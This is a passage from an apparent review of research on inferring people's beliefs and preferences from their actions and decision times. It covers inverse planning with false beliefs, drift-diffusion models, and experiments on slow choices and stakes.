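Evans and colleagues allowed for both false beliefs and temptation. In their model, some people discount hyperbolically, which means they divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but by the thirtieth day she will prefer the $100.

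In one scene, someone takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knows she would give in, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. The algorithm keeps both explanations and tracks how beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If she was sure the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes them. When 40 people wrote their own explanations of the scene, they mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the algorithm also ranked those explanations higher.

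In another test, 50 people saw someone go to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because temptation could explain her visits to the doughnut shop. A model without temptation concluded that she preferred doughnuts. Just over half of the participants (54%) chose the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split.

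People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person pursue goals they already know, and infer from her mistakes what she thinks her controls do. They can then use these inferred beliefs to work out goals they don't know.

They tested the first step on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and played as though gravity were weaker than it was. A slower version of the game's physics explained their play better than the real physics did. The researchers then added an assistant that replaced each command with one that would do what the player seemed to expect. The players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried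 out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is the only one of these studies to infer the beliefs of real people from their actions, but it doesn't establish what the players believed. The assistant also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and the study didn't test an assistant that only slowed the game down. A player who understood gravity perfectly but couldn't react in time might have played the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it is easier.

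Reddy and colleagues tested the second step only in simulation. A standard IRL method, given the inferred beliefs, could recover the goals of a simulated person who had her controls mixed up on a grid. An algorithm that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method, a result they connect with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, study the related case of people who judge a robot's behaviour while holding biased beliefs about how it works.

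A person may also overlook something in plain view. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who prefers a bakery inside a courtyard, which she can reach only through an unlocked building. She treats all buildings as obstacles, so she buys her coffee at a fast-food place instead. The researchers turned this into three grid puzzles in which some walls had passable notches. A simulated person who ignored the notches reached her favourite goal in only one of the three. An algorithm that inferred only her rewards assigned a high probability to her preferring the other goal. One that also inferred whether she had noticed the notches identified her preference correctly.

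Rane and colleagues showed the same paths to 100 people. Only 70% got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% in three easier cases, even though participants didn't have to think of the right explanation themselves. The instructions had told them that some people might not notice the notches, and that everyone would choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by assuming that the person sees the task as it is. It is

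γ × R / (1 − γ)² × D,

where R is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, and D is how far her picture of what follows an action differs from the truth, from 0 to 2. They conclude that the risk can grow rapidly. For someone who takes an open door for a wall, however, D is 2, so with a γ of 0.9 the limit is 180 times R. No observer could lose more than 20 times R in any case, because rewards between −R and R add up to at most 10R in either direction. In such a case the formula says nothing about how bad the mistake would be.

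### Statements about what someone believes

Observers often want to know more than whether a person is right or wrong, such as whether she is unsure or thinks one thing more likely than another. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched a player collect keys to reach one of four gems, some behind locked doors. The player knew which boxes held keys, but the participants did not. If she picked up a red key, she probably wanted a gem behind a red door. If she also needed a blue key but walked past box 1, she presumably believed that it held no blue key. The answers from the paper's algorithm correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings of statements about what the player believed.

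A second study, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), dropped the assumption that the player knows where the keys are. Participants wrote their own sentences about what she believed, and about 200 other people rated how likely a selection of those sentences were to be true. A small language model translated each sentence into a formula about probabilities. "She believes it" became a probability of at least 75%, "it might be" at least 20% and "it must be" at least 95%. An inverse-planning algorithm then calculated how well the formula fitted what the player had done.

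In one scene, the player walks away from box 3, and both people and the algorithm give a higher rating to the statement that she believes it is empty. When she finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, their ratings fall. Their ratings of the statement that she believed this at the start fall less sharply, because she may have been sure then that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought it less likely than box 2 to hold the key. The algorithm can also give a high rating to the statement that she is uncertain, which is different from the observer being uncertain about her.

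Across all 20 scenes, the correlation between the algorithm's output and people's ratings was 0.76. It fell to 0.10 when the algorithm assumed that the player's beliefs were true, and to 0.40 when it assumed that she moved towards her goal without planning to fetch keys. Ying and colleagues chose the probability cut-offs to fit the same ratings, so 0.76 somewhat overstates the match, although they report that the ranking of the models did not depend on this choice.

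They also asked two general-purpose language models to rate the statements directly. The best correlations were 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024 and are far less capable than those of late 2026, so these figures are only of historical interest. Using a language model as a translator lets anyone inspect the formula and the list of explanations that produced an answer, an advantage that doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

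### What the priors contribute

More data does not always make the prior less important. Suppose the student goes to look on 73% of mornings for a year and her beliefs stay the same. The observer will rule out four of the six rows in the table, but the two tied rows will keep the same odds relative to each other that he gave them at the start. If he thought mild preferences were twice as common as strong ones, he will end up 67% sure that she has a mild preference and expects to find the truck, even though her behavior fits the alternative equally well.

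He could break the tie by giving her a $2 voucher for the Mexican truck. This raises her expected gain from looking by $1.50 if she thinks the truck is probably there, but by only 50 cents if she thinks it probably isn't. She would then look on 92% of mornings in the first case and 82% in the second. He has to assume that $2 is worth the same to her whether or not the truck comes. That assumption seems safe for lunch but, as Ann and Beth showed, not for illness.

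Priors also affect how well an algorithm matches human judges. In the study with the well-informed player, Ying and colleagues got their correlation of 0.92 by giving each statement a prior probability of 50%. When they treated every arrangement of keys as equally likely, the correlation fell to 0.86. Under that prior, "there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" starts out more probable than "there is a red key in box 1" because it is true in more arrangements, but people's ratings did not seem to reflect this. Treating arrangements as equally likely may still be better for an observer who wants to be right rather than to match people's ratings.

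The prior on noise also affects the result. Evans and colleagues found that the lower the prior probability they gave to very noisy choices, the more strongly their algorithm inferred that the person with two doughnut visits really preferred the café. An observer who expects people to choose carefully has to find a reason for the one café visit rather than put it down to chance.

Reddy and colleagues needed strong restrictions to get sensible answers. If they watched a person pursue only one known goal, her actions always fitted the false explanation that she believed every button would take her straight there. They ruled this out by watching her pursue several goals. They also tried assuming that whatever she expected a button to do was something another button really did. This assumption helped when a simulated person had mixed up her buttons in the same way everywhere, but its effects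 varied when the mix-up changed from place to place.

### When people do not plan as assumed

A prior gives zero probability to explanations that are missing from the observer's list. Suppose the student likes Korean food best, and walks round the building every day before lunch to stretch her legs. The Lebanese truck is there each time, and she always goes back to the Korean one. If the observer treats each day as a fresh case, then after five days he will be practically certain, wrongly, that she likes Mexican food best. He will also be 70% sure that she has the strong preference and expects to find the Mexican truck.

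If he had given the habit a 10% chance at the start, he would put it at 32% after the same five days. That is better, but someone who badly wants Mexican food and expects to find it would also look almost every time. To tell them apart, he would have to change something, for example by putting up a sign at the office door listing the day's trucks. The hopeful student would read it and stop looking, while the student with the habit would keep walking.

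Chan and colleagues' simulations of biased people showed that errors about planning can be serious. The observer may not notice them. A forum post on IRL that Evans co-wrote points out that a model can accurately predict what is observed and still get the values of hidden variables wrong. The observer in the example predicts the student's walks almost perfectly.

The tests on people might not reveal such errors either. Most compare an algorithm with human judges who are watching an animated figure, and the figure has no beliefs or desires beyond those its designers gave it. If the judges and the algorithm both assume that everyone is going somewhere for a reason, they will agree and may both be wrong about a real person. Baker and colleagues left out five of their original 78 animations because no rational student would have walked that way. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a standard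 other than human judgement. An experimenter could provide one by misleading volunteers about where things are, paying them different amounts for reaching different places, and checking whether an algorithm correctly infers both what they believed and what they wanted.

The planning assumption also limits what these algorithms can learn from a pause, because the people they model need no time to think. In Baker and colleagues' animations, the student stops for one frame when she first sees the far parking spot. If there is a truck in it, the pause is weak evidence, for both the model and the human judges, that it isn't the one she was hoping for, since she would otherwise have kept walking. If the spot is empty, the pause doesn't help them tell which truck she wanted. A real student might also stop because she likes the two trucks about equally and needs time to choose, but the model cannot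 represent this.

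## What models of deliberation predict about decision time

In some models from psychology and economics, unlike the algorithms in the last section, deciding takes time because the person gathers evidence until she has enough. These models predict how long she will take as well as what she will choose, so decision times could be the second kind of data that Hess and Rose had in mind.

The best known of these is the drift-diffusion model. A person choosing between A and B keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. Evidence for A pushes it up and evidence for B pushes it down:

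total after time t = v × t + noise.

The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence accumulates. The noise is a continuous random walk whose variance grows by one per unit of time. She chooses A if the total reaches the boundary, b, and B if it reaches −b. A wider boundary means she is more cautious, because she needs more evidence before choosing. The evidence comes from her eyes when she is judging which of two lights is brighter, but it might come from remembering or imagining each meal when she is choosing between two of them.

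If A is the better option, so that v is positive, the model gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb))

mean time = (b/v) × tanh(vb).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as vb grows. Here it equals the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong ones.

Halving the drift and widening the boundary can slow a person down by exactly the same amount:

| | Drift | Boundary | Correct | Mean time |
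|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| More caution | 1 | 3.06 | 99.8% | 3.05 |

Weaker evidence raises her error rate from about 1 in 56 to 1 in 8, while extra caution lowers it to about 1 in 450. For the driver at the crossing, fog lowers her drift and fear of hurting someone widens her boundary. Both slow her down, but fog leads her to make more mistakes and fear leads her to make fewer.

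### Recovering drift and boundary

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, base their estimation method on the ratio of the average choice to the average response time. When each choice of A is coded as +1 and each choice of B as −1, this ratio equals v/b.

We can see why by working out the average final total in two ways. She always stops at b or −b, so the average is b times the mean choice. The noise averages out to zero, so it is also v times the mean time. Setting the two equal gives

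mean choice / mean time = v/b.

The choices also give the product of v and b, because the logarithm of the odds of choosing A is 2vb. Multiplying the product by the ratio gives v², and dividing it by the ratio gives b².

The person with weaker evidence chooses A 88% of the time, so the odds are 7.4 to 1, their natural logarithm is 2, and vb is 1. Her mean choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, and dividing it by her mean decision time of 3.05 gives v/b = 0.25. Multiplying vb by v/b gives v² = 0.25, and dividing vb by v/b gives b² = 4, which recovers the drift of 0.5 and the boundary of 2.

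Without decision times, the observer has to use the Boltzmann model, from which he can infer only the product of β and the difference in value. If drift is proportional to that difference, β is proportional to the boundary, so a low β may just mean that the person decides in a hurry. With decision times, the observer can measure this haste and allow for it.

Echenique and colleagues don't need a person to face the same choice repeatedly. They assume that drift depends on the features of the two options, and estimate the weights on those features that best fit the person's choices and decision times. They tested this on data from an experiment in which people chose between rewards at different dates. After fitting the model to 100 of each person's choices, they predicted another 40 and got about 6% of them wrong on average. Including decision times improved the predictions and made people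 look more patient than their choices alone suggested.

That is good evidence that decision times contain information about preferences. But the simple form of the method uses one boundary for all of a person's choices, and people may well be more careful with larger sums. If someone doubles her boundary for a large sum, v/b is halved. An observer who uses this ratio and thinks her boundary is unchanged will conclude that the options are closer in value than they are, mistaking her caution for near-indifference. To avoid this, he would need to see enough of her choices about large sums to tell that they are also more consistent.

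People often lean towards one option before they start deliberating. Echenique and colleagues prove that the ratio is still v/b if these leanings vary at random and average out to zero. The formula for the odds is then no longer exact, so the observer can't separate v from b as easily. If a person always leans the same way, for example out of habit, the ratio no longer equals v/b either.

Recorded times also depend on things besides deliberation. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to train reward models, lists the time a person needs to take in the question, along with fatigue, boredom and differences in individual speed. Suppose the first person in the table spends one unit of time reading before she starts to decide. An observer who counts that time as deliberation will estimate a drift of 0.81 and a boundary of 2.47 instead of 1 and 2. The person will seem less well informed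 and more cautious than she is.

### What a low drift can mean

Modellers set the variance of the noise to one by convention. Someone whose evidence grows by 2 per unit of time, with noise twice as large and a boundary of 4, makes the same choices at the same times as the first person in the table. So if one person's estimated drift is half another's, the options may be half as far apart in value for her, or her evidence may be twice as noisy. An observer can use the model to distinguish caution from other causes of delay, but not to distinguish near-indifference from epistemic difficulty.

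Two options can be close in value and still easy to choose between, as in an old example from the psychologist Amos Tversky that Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) discuss in *Time is Knowledge*. People offered a trip to Paris or the same trip plus a dollar take the dollar at once, because that option is clearly better even though the two are almost equal in value. They may think for a long time about Paris or Rome, because they have to work out which trip is better, even though the two may differ in value by far more than a dollar.

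Accuracy is also hard to measure in matters of taste. An experimenter knows which light is brighter, but has no independent way to know whether Paris or Rome is the correct choice for someone. If a person makes the same choice many times, the observer can treat the option she picks more often as the correct one, because in the model a positive drift means choosing A more than half the time. But most people rent a particular flat or accept a particular job only once. A single choice and its decision time can't show whether she would have chosen the same way 88% or 99.8% of the time, the difference that distinguished weak evidence from caution.

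### Not knowing how much is at stake

So far the boundary has been a fixed number. A person who deliberates longer chooses better but spends more time, so she has to decide when to stop. A constant boundary is the best rule if she knows how much better one option is than the other, but not which one is better. Suppose she knows that one of two boxes contains $10 more than the other. If her evidence is evenly balanced after an hour, she knows no more about which box to choose than when she started, and she has just as much to gain from going on.

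Under a constant boundary, the person with weaker evidence is as accurate when she decides quickly as when she decides slowly. She is right 88% of the time whether she takes one unit of time or six. In many experiments, however, slow choices are less accurate than quick ones.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, explain this by assuming that the decision-maker doesn't know how much each option is worth to her, and so doesn't know how much she could lose by choosing wrongly. If her evidence is still balanced after a long time, she concludes that the options are probably about equal and stops. Her boundary therefore shrinks towards zero as she deliberates.

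An earlier version, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), gives an approximate formula. With one unit of noise in the evidence about each option, it is

boundary at time t ≈ 1 / (2c × (1/s² + t)),

where c is the cost of each unit of time and s is the standard deviation of what she thinks an option might be worth. If c is 0.05 and s is 1, the boundary is about 10/(1 + t). Suppose A is really better by one unit. The odds that she chooses correctly at time t are then exp(boundary), because the noise from the two options adds up and the 2 in the earlier formula cancels. If she decides at time 1, when the boundary is 5, she is right 99% of the time. At time 4 the boundary is 2 and she is right 88% of the time, and at time 9 it is 1 and she is right 73% of the time.

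In this model, a long deliberation is usually a sign that she had little to lose by choosing wrongly. But decision time also depends on what she expected at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues compare a choice between two apartments with a choice between two lunches that differ in value by the same amount. They expect the apartments to take longer, because apartments vary more in value and she has to allow for one being much better. If s is 2 for apartments and 1 for lunches, the formula gives boundaries of 8 for apartments and 5 for lunches at time 1, but 1.08 and 1 at time 9. So an observer who sees her spend longer on the apartments can't conclude that she was closer to indifferent between them.

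Fudenberg and colleagues prove that quick choices are better on average if the person has correct beliefs about how much options vary. They haven't proved it for people who are wrong about this, although they expect it to hold approximately if the beliefs are nearly right.

The model also does not distinguish ignorance of facts from value uncertainty. Someone choosing an apartment may be working out how long the commute will take, or how much she minds a long commute. In both cases she is learning how much the apartment is worth to her, and the equations are the same.

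The cost of time matters as much as the evidence. The 2015 version proves that any finite boundary is optimal for some cost of time, at least when the person can stop only at a finite number of moments. That cost can be found by working backwards from the last moment, setting the cost of waiting at each moment equal to what she would expect to gain by waiting if her evidence were exactly at the boundary. She is then indifferent there between stopping and going on, as she must be at an optimal boundary.

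It makes sense for a nurse to demand more and more evidence the longer she thinks about a dose if delay matters less as she goes on, perhaps because the ward is getting quieter. An observer who doesn't know how much the delay matters can't call her stopping rule irrational or infer from it how much she fears a wrong dose.

Assuming that each minute costs the same doesn't fully solve this. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves 2024) shows that for a given quality of evidence, the best stopping rule depends only on the ratio of the cost of time to the stakes. Someone with $10 at stake whose time costs $1 a minute will make the same choices in the same time as someone with $1,000 at stake whose time costs $100 a minute. In Matějka and McKay's model, an observer could tell two such people apart by their effort, but an observer who measures effort in minutes still has to work out what a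 minute is worth to each of them.

### What times reveal when the noise is unknown

Some economists use decision times for the more modest purpose of finding out what someone prefers when her choices vary. Most models assume the variation follows a particular distribution, such as the one behind the Boltzmann formula. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, ask what we can learn without any such assumption. We can learn nothing from choices alone, because even an option she picks most of the time may be worth less to her on average than the alternative.

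In one example, a person chooses between a ticket with a 5% chance of paying $20 and a sure payment of $1. She values an amount x at x to the power α, and α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. She takes the sure dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the ticket is worth 0.05 units more to her on average, because her preference for it can be as large as 2.31 units, while her preference for the dollar never exceeds 0.83.

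Decision times can reveal this kind of lopsidedness if larger differences in value lead to faster decisions. Suppose, to make up some figures, that she takes one second divided by the difference in value. Out of 100 choices, she would make the following:

| Time limit | Ticket | Sure dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 seconds | 20 | 6 |
| 2 seconds | 26 | 37 |
| None | 40 | 60 |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if one option is ahead at every time limit, she must value it at least as much as the other on average. An observer can apply this test without knowing exactly how value relates to time. Here the lead changes, so the test is inconclusive. An observer who looked only at the totals would have wrongly concluded that she values the dollar more. In one published set of repeated choices, slightly more than 60% passed the test.

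The example also raises a doubt about what "on average" means for someone whose tastes change. It measures every value against the sure dollar. If we instead measure values against winning $20, so that the prize always counts as one unit, the average favours the sure dollar. Her choices don't show which scale is right. The method in effect uses the scale on which choices with the same difference in value always take the same time, and this may not be the scale that matters for her welfare.

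If the observer assumes that her valuations vary symmetrically around their average, he can also use decision times to predict choices he has never seen. Suppose she picks a pear over an apple 80% of the time, and values the pear more by m on average. By symmetry, the difference exceeds 2m as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. Larger differences produce faster choices, so these are the fastest quarter of her pear choices, and the slowest choice in that quarter shows how long she takes when the difference is twice its average. He can do the same for the pear and a plum. If she picks the pear over the plum 90% of the time, he uses the slowest choice in the fastest ninth. If the time he finds for the apple is longer than the time for the plum, the apple is closer to the pear in value, so she prefers it to the plum. Comparing average decision times could give the wrong answer.

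All these results assume that only the difference in value systematically affects decision time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the effect is the same for both options. Benkert and colleagues show how to relax this assumption by repeating the test under several assumptions about how much faster one option is. They suggest correcting for a person's general speed by timing her on an easy question, such as her age. This doesn't help if she finds the main question confusing, or if two questions differ in difficulty, as with Paris and Rome. The method uses hesitation to measure near-indifference, so the observer must first rule out the other causes.

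### Very hard problems and quick answers

With a fixed boundary, a lower drift always means a longer decision. But people can often tell in advance that a problem is hard, and may decide it isn't worth the effort. Gonçalves shows that if they deliberate optimally, they choose correctly less often as problems get harder, while the time they take first rises and then falls.

In the table below, a wrong choice costs $10 more than a right one and time costs $1 a minute. In each row, the person picks the boundary that is best for her drift under Gonçalves's equations.

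| Drift | Correct | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 94% | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.14 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.38 |

A person with a drift of 0.5 takes almost the same time to decide as a person with a drift of 1, but makes four times as many mistakes. Decisions are fastest on the hardest problem, where accuracy is little better than chance.

The stakes determine how hard a question must be before thinking time starts to fall. If a wrong choice costs $1,000, someone with a drift of 0.5 should think for about 12 minutes and someone with a drift of 0.25 for about 37. *A robust measure of complexity* (2025) finds the same reversal in a related model, in which people put more effort into the simpler task when the reward is small and into the more complex one when it is large. A quick answer to a hard question can therefore mean that the person didn't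 have much to lose.

Ability has a similar effect. Gonçalves shows that more able people are faster on easy problems but slower on very hard ones, because they still have a reasonable chance of finding the answer. He notes that students who hand in an exam early tend to do either much better or much worse than the rest.

Near-indifference can also lead to quick choices in this model. If drift is proportional to the difference in value, someone who sees from the start that two options are almost equal has little to gain by thinking and picks one straight away. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, she has to deliberate to find out that the same options are almost equal, so she chooses slowly. Gonçalves says that his results require people to recognise difficulty to some extent, and a 2026 version of *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* confirms that time rises steadily with difficulty when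 people don't adjust to it.

Since time alone is unreliable, Gonçalves proposes another way to tell which of two problems is harder. The researcher pays people slightly more for choosing one particular option in each problem and measures how much more often they choose it. On a hard problem, people are less sure which option is better, so a small payment sways them more. The test needs no answer key and works on groups whose members want different things, as long as tastes are distributed the same way for both problems.

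His equations give the size of the effect. Suppose $10 is at stake, each option is equally likely to be the better one, and the experimenter adds $1 to one of them. People with a drift of 1 would choose that option about 1 percentage point more often, and people with a drift of 0.5 about 7 points more often, although both groups take almost the same time to decide. Gonçalves describes the payment as a single cent, which would change choices by less than a tenth of a point even on the harder problem. Detecting that would take an enormous number of choices, so a larger payment seems more practical.

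The 2026 version adds that less able people also respond more to the payment, so a strong response may be due to the person rather than the problem. The response also depends on the stakes. If a wrong choice costs $40 instead of $10, people with a drift of 0.5 take 4.7 minutes, and a $1 payment changes their choices by only about 0.2 points. People with a drift of 1 and $10 at stake respond more than that, so an observer who overlooked the stakes would mistake the harder problem for the easier one. Payments can be used to compare the difficulty of two problems only if people have about the same amount to lose in both.

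## Experiments on slow decisions

Most of the models in the last section predict that people take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Many psychologists have instead assumed that quick choices come from intuition and slow ones from reasoning, so timing people shows which choices come naturally to them. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who decided quickly in a game about sharing money gave more than people who decided slowly. They took this as a sign that people's first instinct is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish.

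### Fast choices and strong preferences

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argued that such findings depend on which options the experimenter offers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people instinctively favour ale or bourbon, and pairs fine ales with cheap bourbons. Most people will strongly prefer the ale and choose it quickly. Those who choose the bourbon will mostly have found the decision close, so they will take longer. A researcher who pairs cheap ales with fine bourbons will instead find that people choose bourbon quickly and ale slowly.

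The first experiment used a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money she and a stranger get. In Zurich, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish option and one that gave the stranger more. A typical selfish choice took 2,822 milliseconds and a typical generous one 3,100. On its own, this result would suggest that people are selfish by instinct, the reverse of what Rand and his co-authors concluded.

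But the participants chose selfishly 64% of the time, and the more often a person did so, the slower her generous choices were compared with her selfish ones. People who chose each option about half the time took equally long over both. Krajbich and colleagues then used each person's choices to estimate how much she cared about the stranger's money, and calculated how much better one option was than the other by her own values. The larger this difference, the faster she chose. When the difference was the same, selfish and generous choices took about equally long.

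Krajbich and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 41 people who each made 216 choices between $25 straight away and up to $54 after a delay of 7 to 200 days. The offers were well balanced, and people took the $25 in 53% of cases, about as quickly as they chose to wait. The researchers then removed about a third of the choices, keeping those in which they expected the $25 to look attractive. In the remaining choices, people took the $25 in 68% of cases, and needed 1,152 milliseconds to choose it, compared with 1,257 to choose to wait. This made impatience look like an instinct until the researchers again controlled for how much better one option was than the other.

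The most convincing test was a version of the sharing game. Each member of a group of four received 40 units of money and decided how many to put in a common pot. For every unit in the pot, each member, including the giver, received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, so contributing a unit cost the giver a net 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1. The same 175 people played at all three rates.

| Cost of giving one unit | Average share given | Share given by the quicker half | Share given by the slower half |
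|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

When giving was cheap, the quicker people gave more than the slower ones, as they had in the 2012 study, but when it was expensive they gave much less. At the middle rate, which the 2012 study had used, the difference was too small to be reliable. The players' instincts presumably didn't change from one rate to the next, so the speed of their choices can't show whether they are generous by nature. Krajbich and colleagues don't deny that people may lean towards generosity, and their results don't apply to experiments that put people under time pressure.

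The dictator game also rules out uncertainty about the payoffs as a cause of hesitation, because participants could see exactly what everyone would get. Someone who chose slowly may have found the options nearly equal, or may have been unsure how much she cared about a stranger. The method treats both cases as a small difference in value, so it can't separate near-indifference from value uncertainty.

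In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the study, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agreed that a quick answer need not be intuitive, but objected that many theories of intuition and reasoning don't claim that it is. On their own theory, people start to reason when they notice a conflict between two answers that came to mind quickly. For example, if Paul belongs to a group that is 99.5% nurses but his description makes him sound like a doctor, the numbers and the description point to different answers. In a 2008 experiment, people who went with the description took about five seconds longer when the numbers conflicted with it than when the two agreed. People who went with the numbers also slowed down when there was a conflict.

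A drift-diffusion model can explain this, since conflicting evidence lowers the drift, but Pennycook and colleagues point to a result that is harder to explain. When the numbers were less lopsided (70% to 30%), conflict slowed people less if they went with the description, but those who went with the numbers took as long as before. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, weaker conflict should speed up both groups, because a person facing a given problem takes equally long on average to reach either answer.

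Their explanation is that people who go with the numbers always have to override a stereotype, which takes time, while some who go with the description never notice a conflict between the two. People are less likely to notice the conflict when the numbers are less extreme. Differences between people might produce a similar pattern, so the result doesn't refute drift-diffusion models in general. But it is a good reason not to treat a quick answer as evidence that a question was easy, because the person may have missed what made it hard.

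### Ranking people who choose alike

If people decide more slowly when they are close to indifferent, an observer can use their speed to work out how close they are. Suppose two people both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks, one after 5 seconds and the other after 10. The quicker one is probably more patient. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) tested whether such guesses are accurate.

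In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Someone who minds losses 1.6 times as much as she enjoys gains would be indifferent. Among the 44 who declined, those who took longer tended to mind losses less, judging by all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). An observer who picked two of these people at random and guessed that the slower one minded losses less would be right roughly 65% of the time. That is impressive for a single question, but he would still often be wrong about a particular person.

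Konovalov and Krajbich got better results by timing people on several questions that almost everyone answered the same way. In four datasets of 19 to 26 people each, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.84.

Konovalov and Krajbich could even estimate a person's preferences without seeing any of her choices. They took the slowest tenth of her decisions, worked out what preferences would make her value the options in each equally, and averaged the results. For example, if she was slow to choose between $25 today and $40 in 30 days, she may discount hyperbolically with a k of 0.02 per day, which would make the two worth the same to her. These estimates correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates based on choices. They point out that this has implications for privacy. Where nearly everyone supports the same candidate, a voter who spends a long time in the booth may reveal her dissent.

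Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same gambles twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.40 seconds for the ones they repeated. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how close the options seemed.

An observer who compares two people in this way has to assume that they are about equally cautious. If one is more cautious, and so has a wider boundary, she will be slow even when her preference is strong. The correlations show that differences in caution didn't obscure differences in preference in these experiments, where little money was at stake and a typical choice took one to three seconds. Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that the method may not extend to slower and more complex decisions. Their evidence also overlaps with the 2015 study, because the choices between money now and money later came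 from the same 41 people.

### Raising the price of a mistake

People in these experiments were often slowest when choosing between nearly equal options, where a wrong choice would lose them almost nothing. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which participants had a fixed amount of time and earned money for each choice. They spent too long on near ties, and earned more when the researchers cut their choices short.

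To measure how stakes affect decision time, an experimenter has to vary the stakes while keeping the question the same. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues did this in 2019 with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, for a correct answer. Others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

The students answered questions that people often get wrong. In an arithmetic problem, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, though many people say 10. The students also estimated how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. In this problem, 1% of women her age have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%,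 and most people guess far too high. In a card puzzle, the students had to pick the cards that would show whether a rule was true.

| Question | Seconds, low bonus | Seconds, high bonus | Correct, low bonus | Change with high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick arithmetic | 157 | 213 | 38% | +10 points |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | −5 points |
| Card puzzle, everyday setting | 106 | 135 | 59% | +3 points |
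| Risk problem, in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | −3 points |
| Risk problem, in numbers of people | 369 | 560 | 25% | +8 points |

Across all the tasks, the students took 39% longer when offered the high bonus. Only the improvement in arithmetic was statistically reliable. A sixth task, which measured how far an irrelevant number shifted students' estimates, showed no improvement. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results, and on average they expected performance to improve by about 25%.

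These results suggest that response time is a weak clue to stakes. Students thought less than 50% longer when the stakes were a hundred times higher, but they spent more than three times as long on the risk problem stated in numbers of people as on the everyday card puzzle. In Gonçalves's model, someone with a drift of 0.5 should think about ten times as long when the stakes rise from $10 to $1,000. To explain the small increase, Enke and colleagues suggest that thinking may be unpleasant, or that the students may have been overconfident or doubted that more thought would help. On the arithmetic problems, students rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average, but only 39% of their answers were correct.

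The results also undermine one way to tell caution from difficulty. In the drift-diffusion model, caution and difficulty both slow people down, but caution raises accuracy and difficulty lowers it. The students became more careful without becoming much more accurate. Suppose people answering a two-option question take 39% longer when the bonus rises, and get it right as often as before. An observer who applies the formulas from the last section will conclude that their boundary widened by 18% and their drift fell by 15%, and so will think the question got harder even though only the bonus changed.

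More caution can even increase mistakes if someone is thinking about a problem in the wrong way, because the evidence she gathers favours the wrong answer. With a drift of 0.5 in the wrong direction, widening the boundary from 2 to 3 lowers her chance of being right from 12% to 5%. Enke and colleagues similarly conclude that solving these problems depends more on looking at them the right way than on effort. Among students with the same bonus, each extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers.

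The experiment used puzzles chosen because they mislead people, so its results probably understate how much being careful helps with other tasks. For example, a nurse who recounts a dose already knows how to count, so can expect to catch a mistake.

### Raising the value of every option

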